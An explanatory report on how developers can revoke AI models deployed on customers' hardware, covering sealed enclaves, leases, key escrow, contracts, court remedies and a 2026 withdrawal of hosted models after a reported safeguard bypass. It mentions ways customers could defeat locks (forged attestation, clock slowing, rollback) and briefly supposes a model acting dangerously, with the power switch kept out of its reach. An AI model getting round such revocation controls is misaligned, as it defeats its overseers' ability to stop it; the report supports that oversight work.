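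A developer of a sealed model can honestly promise that it has no hidden switches, but not that it has no switch at all, because whoever controls the key-release service can prevent the next restart. Attestation can help to prove that there are no hidden switches. An independent auditor could read the source code, build the disk image from it and confirm that its fingerprint matches that of the image running at the hospital. That would expose a secret date lock like the one on the Polish train, if the auditor understood the code well enough to find it.

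### Notice periods

A notice period requires the developer to keep the model running for a fixed time after announcing a revocation. This gives the customer time to find a replacement, correct a mistake or go to court. Microsoft's two months' notice may have been enough to save data but not to replace a whole system, judging by how many Russian companies still depended on foreign software in 2026.

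The model doesn't have to keep running for a full lease after the notice period ends. Suppose a contract requires 60 days' notice and the software uses 30-day leases. If the developer keeps issuing full leases until day 60, the model can run until day 90. The developer can prevent this by shortening the last few leases so that they all end on day 60.

Advance notice also gives a dishonest customer time to collect the model's answers for distillation. The contract could require 60 days' notice for an unpaid bill and almost none if the model turns out to help people make weapons. The customer would then want a narrow definition of an emergency, because a developer that wanted to act quickly could otherwise call almost anything an emergency.

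### Escrowed keys

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral company holds a copy of the decryption key and releases it if an agreed event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy or a long failure of its key-release service. This protects the customer if the developer disappears, but it is less useful in a dispute over misuse, because the escrow company would have to decide who was right.

Where the key goes matters more than who holds it, so the escrow company should run its own key-release service rather than give the hospital the key as an ordinary file, which the hospital could keep. The company would also have to renew the lease and keep up with security updates, so escrow is a continuing job.

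The escrow company becomes another place from which someone could steal the key. The developer can reduce this risk by splitting the key among several companies, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a small example, let the key be 7. The developer picks a secret random number, say 3, and calculates three shares, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

| Company | Calculation | Share |
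|---|---|---|
| A | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 | 2 |
| C | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 | 5 |

Companies A and B can recover the key together. B's share minus A's is 2 − 10 = −8, which is equivalent to 3 because the scheme uses only remainders after division by 11. Subtracting 3 from A's share of 10 gives the key, 7. Company A alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key from 0 to 10 fits its share equally well. A real system uses much larger numbers and should combine the shares inside the TEE, so that no company ever sees the whole key.

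### Joint control of the switch

The developer and the customer could also share control by adding an arbiter that both trust. The sealed software would accept a lease renewal only if at least two of the three had signed it:

| Situation | Developer | Customer | Arbiter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewal | Signs | Signs | Not needed | The model continues |
| Revocation that the arbiter supports | Refuses | Signs | Refuses | The model stops when the lease ends |
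| Revocation that the arbiter rejects | Refuses | Signs | Signs | The model continues |
| Developer goes out of business | Can't sign | Signs | Signs | The model continues |

The signatures must authorize renewals, because the customer could block a jointly signed stop command. The key-release service must follow the same two-of-three rule, or the developer could overrule the arbiter at the next restart. The arbiter also needs to decide quickly or be able to sign short extensions while it considers a dispute, because a slow decision would otherwise have the same effect as a revocation.

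The developer gives up the power to revoke the model on its own, which it may refuse to do for a model that could be dangerous. It also has to consider where the arbiter is. If the arbiter is in the customer's country, a government like Russia's, which considered waiving the penalties for piracy, might pressure it to keep signing. The customer might worry that an arbiter in the developer's country would be pressured to stop. They could choose one in a third country, but Intel and NVIDIA could still revoke the certificates that the hardware needs for attestation.

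## What can contracts and courts do when the technical switch fails?

If a customer keeps running a revoked model, the developer can sue to enforce the license. Lawsuits are slow and depend on evidence that the customer controls, but they work on customers that have money and a reputation to lose. They are also the only option for a developer that shipped readable weights.

### What ending the license changes

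If a hospital keeps using a model after the developer ends its license, it breaches the contract. It may also infringe copyright, because loading a file into a computer's memory makes a copy. But if the hospital's server loaded the model before the license ended and has kept it running since, it made that copy with permission, so breach of contract is the simpler claim.

Closing a customer's account would prevent new downloads, but it wouldn't affect the copy already on the customer's machine. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, for example, describes a setup in which the customer uses its license to download the software and can then copy it internally, so that it needs no network access while running.

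A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. To stop someone who got the weights from a leak, the developer needs a right it can enforce against strangers, such as copyright or trade secret protection.

### Does copyright protect weights?

American courts don't appear to have settled whether copyright covers a model's weights. Copyright protects creative work by humans, and a training program sets the weights automatically. A developer can argue that its staff made creative choices about the training data and the model's design, but a court might decide that those choices are too far removed from the weights, or that the weights are purely functional. The European Union has a separate right for databases, but it may not help because it protects investment in collecting existing data rather than creating new data.

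Copyright does cover the human-written software that comes with the weights. This helps the developer against a customer that keeps using its inference server, but a customer with readable weights can switch to free inference software.

Trade secret law better suits weights that a developer ships privately. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, whether or not a human wrote it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encryption and confidentiality clauses count towards those steps. Google's terms for its air-gapped cloud require customers to keep the hardware in secured rooms, escort visitors and restrict external storage devices.

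Trade secret law doesn't protect weights that a developer has published. In the US, it also generally permits reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. A customer that extracted the weights from its own server might use this as a defence, so licenses usually forbid reverse engineering.

### What current licenses require

Developers' standard terms differ most in their provisions for checking that a customer has deleted the model. Cohere's *Client License Agreement*, updated in July 2026, and Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) cover models that customers get through another company. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) covers weights that anyone who accepts the terms can download.

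| | Cohere | Mistral AI | Google, air-gapped | Meta, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for ending use | Material breach not fixed within 14 days, or insolvency | Material breach not fixed within 30 days, or the end of either side's contract with the partner | Includes breach of the security rules or suspected use to build a competing product | Any breach |
| Deletion | Within 5 days | Within 7 days | Required, with no number of days | Required, with no number of days |
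| Certificate of deletion | If Cohere asks | Always | Not in these terms | None |
| Audit | On 10 days' notice, until a year after the license ends | Once a year on 30 business days' notice, until a year after the terms end; reseller customers only | Under separate verification terms | None |

Mistral's terms also allow it to suspend a customer whose continued use could cause "risk or harm" to anyone, which would cover a model that turned out to be dangerous. But Mistral states in those terms that it has no access to the customer's infrastructure, so it would have to rely on a customer running the model on its own machines to obey the suspension.

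Google keeps more control over the foundation models in its agent platform by offering them only as a service it operates. It doesn't license them to the customer and forbids downloading any part of them, so a customer that copied one would never have had permission to hold the copy.

Meta's license has little practical force after termination. The customer must "delete and cease use" of the model, but Meta has no right to inspect and usually doesn't know who has a copy. Meta has since given up the right to terminate over misuse for one model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer in August under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. The copyright license in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so Meta can't withdraw it from a user who misuses the model.

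### Who keeps a fine-tuned version?

A hospital may have fine-tuned the model on its own records, which changes the weights but leaves most of the developer's work in them. If the license required deleting only the original file, the hospital could keep a slightly altered model that worked just as well.

Mistral's terms close this gap by requiring the customer to destroy customised versions too. Google owns the intellectual property in fine-tuned Google models and requires customers to delete them. It also promises that nobody else may use them without the customer's permission, even after the agreement ends, so nobody uses the fine-tuned model. Cohere forbids customers to modify its models in the first place.

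Meta's license is less clear about whether customers must delete fine-tuned versions. Customers own the changes they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. The duty to delete applies to the "Llama Materials", which include any portion of the model, so Meta could argue that the duty covers a fine-tuned version. The customer could answer that it owns that version. Mistral AI's research license avoids this argument by requiring people to delete derivatives as well.

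Fine-tuning with an adapter makes the separation easier. The hospital can delete the original model and keep the adapter, a small file of added weights that contains what the hospital taught the model. The adapter is of little use without the original model, but the hospital can at least keep its confidential data from the developer.

### From a warning letter to a seizure

A developer normally starts with the cheapest step. The times for court proceedings below are rough and assume an American court.

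| Step | What the developer has to show | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A breach of the license | 14 days for Cohere's customers to fix it, 30 for Mistral's |
| Audit | A right to audit in the contract | From 10 days' notice to about six weeks |
| Injunction | A probable win, and harm that money can't repair | Days for an emergency order, weeks or months for a longer one |
| Damages | A breach and the amount of the loss | Often more than a year |
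| Seizure | A stolen trade secret, its location, and a likelihood that the holder would hide or destroy it | Days, with a hearing within a week of the order |

Following the contract can take weeks. If Cohere waited for each stage to finish, the process would take 29 days, with 14 for the customer to fix the breach, 5 to delete the model and 10 before an audit. The same steps take about 79 days under Mistral's partner terms, which include a period of 30 business days (six weeks). Mistral's separate terms for products on customers' own infrastructure require only 10 business days' notice for an audit (Mistral AI, 2026). A developer can save time by announcing the audit while the earlier deadlines are running, but the customer would then know that an auditor was coming.

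An auditor can check the number of servers against the license, read logs and interview staff. Mistral's terms for deployment on customer infrastructure require the customer to give access to its premises and computers, and to pay for the audit if it reveals a breach. Refusing access is another breach, but the auditor can't force entry, so the developer would have to go to court.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The hospital's managers could face fines or jail for ignoring one, so it is the strongest tool against an organisation that generally obeys the law. But a developer that has lost only license fees may not get one before trial. Internet Cases' *Software reseller not entitled to preliminary injunction to protect customer relationships* describes a software dispute in which a court refused an early injunction because money could make up for the reseller's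 losses. A developer has a better case if it can show that the hospital is likely to leak the weights, since no payment would make them secret again. The judge would also consider how switching off the model would affect patients.

Damages compensate the developer after the harm is done. The loss from a leak is harder to calculate than unpaid fees. Under the Code of Virginia's *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000), compensation for misusing a trade secret includes the benefit the other side gained. The developer would still have to prove how much the hospital used the model.

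American trade secret law also lets a judge order officers to seize property without warning its holder, if the judge finds that the holder would evade an ordinary order. This suits cases where a rogue insider has the weights on a portable drive. It is a poor fit for a working hospital, because the officers might have to take a server that other systems depend on and could miss copies stored elsewhere.

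### How can anyone prove deletion?

An honest manager may sign a certificate of deletion without knowing that a backup of the model exists. The certificate is mainly useful later, if the customer keeps using the model, because having signed a false certificate makes it harder for the customer to claim that the use was a mistake.

An auditor can find the model on a disk but can't rule out a hidden copy, because an employee could take a drive home before the inspection.

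Breaches are even harder to detect on air-gapped machines, because the developer gets no network signals from them and the customer writes its own usage reports. Evidence is more likely to come from a former employee, or from documents that a court orders the customer to hand over during a lawsuit. But the developer needs some reason to suspect a breach before it can sue, and Mistral's watermarks won't provide one if the copy never leaves the customer's building.

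A sealed model can provide better evidence. When the license ends, the software inside the TEE could erase the decryption key and the readable weights, then sign a receipt with a key that only the approved software can use. The customer could carry the receipt out of an air-gapped site on a memory stick. Unless someone had broken the TEE, the receipt would prove that one session had ended properly, but it would not rule out earlier extraction of the weights.

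### Revlon's midnight shutdown

A developer may want to disable the model without waiting for a court. Lawyers call this self-help, and it can expose the developer to a larger claim than the one it had against the customer.

In the best-known case, the cosmetics company Revlon hired Logisticon, a small software firm, to write inventory software under a $1.2 million contract. According to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990), Revlon complained that the software didn't work and announced on October 9, 1990, that it would withhold further payments. A week later, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers at night and disabled the software. Two distribution centres stopped for three days, and Revlon sent hundreds of workers home.

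Logisticon's president said the firm had been forced to use "the only leverage available". Revlon sued and called the shutdown extortion. Gitter (1993), in *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*, puts the delayed deliveries at $20 million, more than sixteen times the value of the contract. The companies settled on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on whether Logisticon had acted lawfully.

A vendor did win a case in Minnesota the following year. It had remotely deactivated its software after two farm-equipment dealers stopped paying for their leased computers and software. Gitter reports that the court found the contract authorised the deactivation.

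### Virginia treats a lease and a stop command differently

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) is a model law for software contracts that only Virginia and Maryland adopted. It has unusually detailed rules on remote shutdowns. Under the Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help*, a developer that wants to disable software after cancelling a license must meet these conditions:

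- The customer has separately agreed to a term allowing electronic self-help. Signing the license as a whole isn't enough.
- The developer has told a person named by the customer what the breach is and whom to contact about it.
- At least 45 days have passed since that person received the notice.
- The developer has no reason to know that the shutdown will seriously harm public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest in a way that substantially affects outsiders.

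The law bans electronic self-help entirely for mass-market software. If a developer breaks the rules, the customer can recover its direct losses, and it can sometimes recover wider business losses even if the license excludes them. Cohere's and Mistral's terms both exclude these wider losses and cap the developer's total liability at the customer's last twelve months of payments.

The public-health condition could prevent a developer from shutting down a hospital's model even after 45 days' notice. Google's terms for air-gapped deployments forbid clinical use of its generative AI, which should reduce the danger to patients if a hospital follows them. If the model is helping someone make a weapon, the developer would have to ask a court for an emergency order instead of waiting 45 days.

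Virginia is more lenient towards an automatic lock. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic regulation of performance* (2000) lets a developer include a restraint that prevents use after the contract's stated duration. Refusing to lift such a restraint doesn't count as self-help. A lease that ends on the same day as the contract therefore looks much safer than a remote stop command, provided it doesn't block the hospital's access to its own records.

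The legal status of a 30-day lease inside a three-year contract is less certain. The developer can cite a term that allows renewable leases, but the law doesn't permit an automatic restraint as a remedy for breach. If the developer stopped renewing in the second year because of an unpaid bill, the hospital could argue that this was in effect self-help.

### When a remote lock becomes computer misuse

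Disabling a customer's software can also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, if the developer damages a computer without authorisation. A hidden lock is especially risky. *New Jersey Federal Court Rules That Allegation of Time Bomb in Software* (2009) reports that a judge let such a claim go forward over an alleged "time bomb" in business software. The ruling did not decide whether the vendor had broken the law.

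A broad clause about updates may not protect the developer. Sony's license allowed automatic updates, but a court let computer-misuse and property claims proceed after an update disabled a customer's Sony Dash, according to Internet Cases' *Case shows the surprising narrowness of a key hacking statute definition*. Even a small mistake can lead to years of litigation. In Justia's *Turner v. Hubbard Systems, Inc* (2017), a customer with a permanent license received a key that expired on May 31, 2011. The vendor sent a replacement the next day, but the customer sued, and the case was before a federal appeals court six years later.

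Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990) makes it a crime to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a program or data, so a supplier that logs in to disable software needs the customer's permission. But English courts don't always order suppliers to remove a lock. Pinsent Masons (2018) describes a car dealership, Blade, whose software supplier locked it out remotely in a dispute over money. Blade told the High Court that the lock was causing irreparable harm, but the court left the lock in place.

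Under these cases, a developer is better off telling the customer about the lock before the customer signs. A developer that describes the lease, the notice period and what happens when the lease expires in a separately signed clause is in a much stronger position than one that relies on a general right to update its software.

### Why a weak lock still has legal force

The anti-circumvention rules in Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, ban bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. They also ban supplying tools made for that purpose.

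A lock "effectively" controls access if, in ordinary operation, a user needs a key or a process authorised by the copyright owner to get in, even if the lock is easy to break. In 2000, a federal court in New York applied the DMCA to DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, and rejected the argument that DVD encryption was too weak to count. A developer may therefore have a claim against a customer who edits out a simple license check. The developer can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving its actual loss.

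Going back to an older software version may also count as circumvention under the DMCA. In *Eclipse Gaming Systems, LLC v. Antonucci*, a maker of gaming machines was in a dispute over unpaid royalties when its software supplier installed an update with a license check. The customer called the check a time bomb and went back to an earlier version without it. The supplier claimed that this violated the DMCA, and the court refused to dismiss the claim, according to Internet Cases' *Installing earlier software version that lacked license check feature triggered DMCA anticircumvention*. A hospital that restored an old image to avoid a lease could face the same argument.

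The law would probably also cover forging an attestation or slowing the clock, since both defeat the lock. It is less likely to cover a hospital that leaves its server on, and it probably doesn't cover saving answers for distillation, which bypasses nothing.

Section 1201's main weakness is that it protects only copyrighted works. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the developer has to argue that the lock also controls access to its inference software. Encrypting the software and the weights together strengthens this argument. Sunstein's *Software Makers Take Note Court Defines Circumvention Downward* gave similar advice after a 2010 ruling that a customer could bypass a dongle without violating the DMCA. The court later withdrew that opinion and decided the case on other grounds, but a lock that controls decryption remains the safer choice.

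The European Union's 2001 copyright directive also requires member states to prohibit people from knowingly circumventing effective technical measures. A separate directive covers computer programs and targets the distribution or commercial possession of tools whose sole purpose is to defeat protection. A European court would have to decide whether weights are protected at all and, if so, whether they are part of a program. The answer could determine whether the hospital itself broke anti-circumvention law by removing the lock.

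### Customers that courts can't reach

A foreign government may be immune from the developer's lawsuit, and its own courts may not rule against it. A private customer can be equally safe from a lawsuit if its government dislikes the developer's country. After Western companies withdrew from Russia, for example, Russian officials discussed easing piracy penalties. Cohere's license bans use in Russia, China, Iran and four other countries. The ban helps Cohere refuse customers there at the start, but gives it little extra power over weights already in those countries.

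When an insolvent customer files for bankruptcy, American law automatically stops most creditors from taking its property or enforcing old debts. The law also often overrides clauses that end a contract because of insolvency, like the one in Cohere's license, although exceptions can cover intellectual property. A developer might therefore need the bankruptcy court's permission before it stops renewing a lease. If it won damages, it might collect only a small part of them. Meanwhile, the customer's servers could be auctioned with the weights still on their disks.

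Third parties who obtain leaked weights have no contract with the developer, which often can't identify them. Wide publication can also destroy the secrecy that trade secret law requires. The developer could still sue the customer that leaked the weights, but its case against everyone else might depend on whether copyright protects weights.

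## What do partial revocation rights accomplish?

A developer that has sealed its model, built in a lease and written a careful contract can let the lease lapse, refuse the next key or go to court. If the customer resists, each of these takes days, weeks or longer, whereas the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it from everyone in an evening. Whether the slower options are fast enough depends on why the developer wants the model to stop.

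### How two hosted models disappeared in an evening

Anthropic had to do this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two shared one underlying model, released on June 9, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. On the night of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

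Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access to them, posted a notice at 9:26 p.m. saying Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves that notice. Anthropic's older models kept working, so customers could use those instead.

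Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the Commerce Department let a list of named organisations use Mythos again two weeks after the order. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. Fable returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests.

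*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is far from clear that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. The rules for future restrictions are also unclear. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

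### The same order applied to copies on customers' hardware

Suppose Fable had also been running as a sealed model in forty hospitals, with 30-day leases renewed weekly. On June 12, each lease would have had between 23 and 30 days left.

| Deployment | When the model would have stopped |
|---|---|
| Hosted | The same evening |
| Sealed and connected, renewed weekly | By June 19, when the last server received a signed refusal |
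| Sealed and disconnected, 3-day lease renewed daily | June 14 or 15 |
| Sealed and disconnected, 30-day lease renewed weekly | July 5 to 12 |
| Sealed, without a lease | At the next restart |
| Plain weights | Whenever the customer chose to stop |

The government lifted its order on June 30, after 18 days, so a hospital that disconnected its server and had a 30-day lease would never have lost the model. Without a lease, the outcome would have depended on when each server happened to restart. If the forty servers each restarted every 90 days, with the restarts spread evenly, about eight would have gone down during the order.

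Anthropic would probably have had to refuse keys to hospitals abroad. American export rules restrict sending a decryption key if the sender knows that this will release controlled technology without a license. Anthropic could have argued that a sealed model releases nothing, because the hospital's staff never see the weights, but few companies would want to test that argument during a dispute with the government.

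Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Commerce Department could therefore have banned new shipments of plain weights with less legal doubt than it faced over hosted access. But a ban on shipments doesn't retrieve files already abroad, and Anthropic could only have asked its customers to stop using them.

An American hospital might have obeyed the order more precisely than Anthropic did, because it knows who its employees are and could have barred only the foreign nationals among them from using the model. But Anthropic would have had to trust that the hospital had done so.

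The repair would also have been slower with sealed copies, because Anthropic would have had to approve a new disk image, reject the old one and wait for each hospital to restart. With the hosted model, it added its new filter once, for everybody. A customer with plain weights could have run the model without the filter.

### Which purposes can wait a month?

The June order demanded an immediate stop, but many revocations are less urgent.

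| Purpose | Speed needed | 30-day lease | Refused restart | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a customer that hasn't paid | Weeks | In time | Often late, at a limited cost | Late, but damages can cover the delay |
| Recalling a flawed version | Hours to weeks | In time for minor flaws | In time if the customer cooperates | Rarely needed |
| Stopping misuse by a customer | Hours or days after discovery | Usually late | Unreliable | Sometimes in time, if a court can reach the customer |
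| Containing a theft | Before the thief extracts the weights | Late against a skilled thief | In time if the thief must switch the server off | Late once copies spread |
| Stopping a model that itself behaves dangerously | Seconds to hours | Late | Late | Late |

A lease works best for unpaid bills. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a month under a three-year contract and stops paying. An extra 30 days of use costs the developer $100,000, less than 3% of the contract's value, and a court can award that sum later. Once the lease expires, the customer has to ask the developer for a renewal, which puts the developer in a much better position than having to chase the customer.

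Revoking a flawed version can be far more urgent. If an update makes a model misread drug doses, patients could be hurt the same day. But the hospital also wants to prevent that, so a phone call will stop the model sooner than any lease would. Technical revocation mainly helps with forgotten copies, and it prevents a technician from restoring the flawed version by mistake.

Discovering misuse is usually the slowest part of stopping it, because the developer of a sealed model can't see the prompts. Suppose it takes 60 days to learn that a customer is using the model to plan cyberattacks. With a 30-day lease, the misuse can last 90 days. Cutting the lease by 90%, to three days, reduces this by only 30%, to 63 days. Unless the developer has a way to hear about misuse, such as a contact for whistleblowers, a very short lease inconveniences honest customers for a modest gain.

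Revocation helps against theft only until a readable copy of the weights leaks, since a lease has no effect on that copy. A burglar who steals a sealed server has to unplug it, which clears the weights from memory. If the hospital reports the theft promptly, the developer can refuse to issue the next key, and the burglar has only an encrypted file. This fails if the burglar also takes an on-site key manager, or if an insider has already extracted the weights.

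If the model itself is causing harm, even a three-day lease is far too slow. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that detecting and stopping a dangerous action take less time than the AI system needs to carry it out.

Only somebody at the site, or an automatic rule in the sealed software, can act that fast on a self-hosted model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers set up a direct line to their cloud provider, whose staff can physically shut down the hardware. A hospital that hosts the model is in effect its own cloud provider, so the developer should have the phone number of someone there who is on duty at night and allowed to cut the power. The power switch shouldn't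 be on any system that the model can operate. This works as long as the customer also wants the model to stop. The developer has no remedy that works within hours against a customer that is deliberately using a dangerous model.

### Corrections short of a shutdown

Shutting down a model is often more than the problem requires. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew on the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents and sorted the possible responses into five kinds. *Deployment Corrections* applies them to models that the developer still controls and warns that its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. Some of them could carry over to a sealed model if the developer prepares them before shipping:

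| Correction | Hosted example | Possible equivalent for a sealed model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account | Refuse one customer's keys |
| Limit frequency | Cap requests per hour | Put a lower cap in the next lease renewal |
| Restrict abilities | Filter dangerous answers | Approve only an image with the filter |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications | Rely mainly on the contract |
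| Shut down | Withdraw the model | End all leases and key releases |

The cap on requests is the most promising of the middle options, because the developer can change it without building a new image. The sealed software would need to read the cap from each signed renewal. A developer with mild suspicions about a customer could then cut that customer to a tenth of its normal use while investigating. A hospital under such a cap could keep using the model for its most urgent work.

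O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into preparing, monitoring, acting and following up. In one hypothetical scenario, a hosted model begins at about 1 a.m. to give answers unrelated to users' questions. When customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule suspends access for all but essential users. The night team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m. and shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, because the response plan already authorizes it to do so.

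A developer of sealed models could copy the plan but not the monitoring. If forty hospitals each saw a few strange answers, no one would have the combined figures that trigger the rule. The developer could ask customers to send counts of bad answers with their renewal requests. These counts would reveal no prompts, but they would arrive only once a week.

The same research recommends that customers in critical fields keep a fallback, such as an older model, other software or human staff, and that contracts require any partner holding the weights to follow the developer's corrections. A later paper, *AI Debris* (2026), proposes making someone formally accountable for the risks left behind by a withdrawn system. For a self-hosted model, this person would have to find the old backups and confirm that staff had moved to the replacement. The paper concedes that without some legal protection for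 honest reporting, the organisations with the least to hide may be the only ones to adopt its procedure.

### What safety frameworks say about self-hosted copies

Developers that sell self-hosted models tend to present their lack of access as an advantage. In its safety framework, Cohere (2025) lists private deployments among its secure options because it has no access to the customer's data or computing environment. This protects data such as a hospital's records, but it also means Cohere can't monitor the model or change it from outside, and incident response depends on being able to do both.

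Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) doesn't apply to products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, so limits on using those products have to come from contracts such as Mistral's partner terms.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models comes closer to covering these copies. Its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, deals with security measures and incident reporting. Companies that sign it commit to protecting a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. A copy in a hospital is neither public nor deleted, so the commitment seems to last as long as the copy does. However, it doesn't require companies to be able to switch the copy off.

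### When the law requires a withdrawal

Under the EU's AI Act, withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new customers, while recalling it means getting it back from existing customers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Recall is the relevant measure for a self-hosted copy because the customer already has it.

Article 20 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. This duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The later date covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

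A national authority can also order a recall and set a deadline of up to 15 working days, or about three weeks. A disconnected server with a 30-day lease renewed weekly always has at least 23 days left. A developer relying on that lease alone would therefore miss the deadline at any hospital that ignored its letters, but a 14-day lease would meet it.

The "provider" isn't always the model's developer. A hospital that builds its own high-risk system around a licensed model may itself be the provider, and then it has the duty to switch the system off. This makes sense because the hospital controls the machine.

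The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine the developer for refusing. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't specify how a developer should recall weights that it can't reach.

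California's legislature faced that problem in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of models and modified versions they controlled. The limit responded to concerns from developers of open models, who feared being liable for copies on strangers' computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, the narrower law California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

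A developer that seals a model on a hospital's machine holds the next key but not the machine, so it is hard to say whether the developer "controls" the model. If it does, a rule like SB 1047's would give developers a reason to hand over plain weights instead, because sealing the model would leave them with some control and therefore with the legal duty to shut it down. A better rule for dangerous models would require developers to keep a working means of revocation as a condition of shipping them.

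### What it costs to have a switch

A revocation mechanism can shut models off by accident. If the developer's renewal service breaks down for longer than the leases allow, every customer loses the model at about the same time, including hospitals that would otherwise have helped each other through an outage. Fallbacks reduce the harm, but they cost money to maintain and staff forget how to use them.

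Developers will also revoke the wrong customers' models. Suppose a developer has 200 customers, one of whom is misusing the model, and its review wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would cut off about four innocent customers along with the guilty one. Checking each flag before revocation can catch many of these mistakes, but it takes time that an emergency may not allow.

The June withdrawal may have been a mistake. Anthropic tested the reported technique and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. Rozenshtein reports the government's side through David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, who said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic's account is supported by more published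 detail, though the company had an obvious interest in the result. A hosted service can undo a mistaken withdrawal quickly, but an air-gapped hospital whose model had erased itself would have to wait for someone to bring a new key.

Somebody may steal the keys behind the switch. A thief with the key that signs stop commands could shut down every connected customer. A thief with the renewal key could keep revoked customers running and perhaps sell them the service. Theft of the decryption key would be worse, because it would expose the weights. The developer should keep these keys separate so that one theft doesn't expose all three. It can also build a maximum lease length into the sealed software, which would stop a thief from signing a single renewal that lasts fifty years. Replacing a stolen signing key means shipping a new image, and servers running the old image will accept the thief's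 signatures until they restart.

Governments can pressure whoever is able to revoke a model. An unnamed industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. NVIDIA made a related objection to kill switches in chips. A European hospital might therefore prefer plain weights to a sealed model with a three-day lease.

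A longer lease gives such a customer some protection against an unjustified order by delaying its effect, as a 30-day lease would have done in June. It also weakens enforcement of justified orders, because the software has no way to check whether an order is justified and delays them all. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a defined process. Published rules would also help customers judge the risk before they sign.

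The least visible drawback of partial revocation rights is false confidence. O'Brien and colleagues worry that competition could push companies to play down risks before release and rely too heavily on corrections afterwards. Developers of self-hosted models may similarly be tempted to ship to more customers because the protection seems good. Suppose a developer would trust ten customers with plain weights, at a leak risk of 2% each and about 18% overall. If sealing the model cuts each customer's risk to 0.5% and the developer responds by selling to fifty, the overall risk rises to about 22%, even though the risk per customer is four times lower.

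That trade may still be worthwhile for an ordinary commercial model, since the developer has five times as many paying customers, but it is a bad one for a model that could help someone build a weapon.
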